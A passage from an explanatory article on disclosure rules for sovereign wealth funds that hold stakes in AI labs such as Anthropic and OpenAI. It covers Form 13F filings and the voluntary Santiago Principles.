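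Form 13F reports may reveal more about ownership, because investment managers with at least $100 million in American-listed shares must list their holdings in them every quarter. PIF and Mubadala already file them. The first reports to include Anthropic will cover the end of December 2026 and are due by mid-February 2027. If MGX or its parent files one, it could settle much of the uncertainty about who owns the FTX shares, but it wouldn't show unlisted Class N shares, side letters or commercial contracts. OpenAI shares won't appear in these reports until the company lists.

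### The Santiago Principles

Sovereign wealth funds also have a voluntary code, the Santiago Principles, a set of 24 standards that a group of funds agreed on in 2008 with help from the International Monetary Fund, when Western governments were worried about their purchases. Under the principles, funds should invest on economic and financial grounds and disclose any other considerations that affect their decisions. A fund's managers should be able to operate independently of its owner, and the fund should publish its general approach to voting its shares and follow the laws of the countries where it invests.

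QIA says it follows these standards, but it isn't clear whether MGX does. Even a fund that follows them could consider strategic aims if it disclosed them.

Under one principle, a fund should not use inside information or influence from its government to compete with private investors. The principle doesn't stop a fund from passing what it learns about a company to its government, which is what worries the labs' critics.
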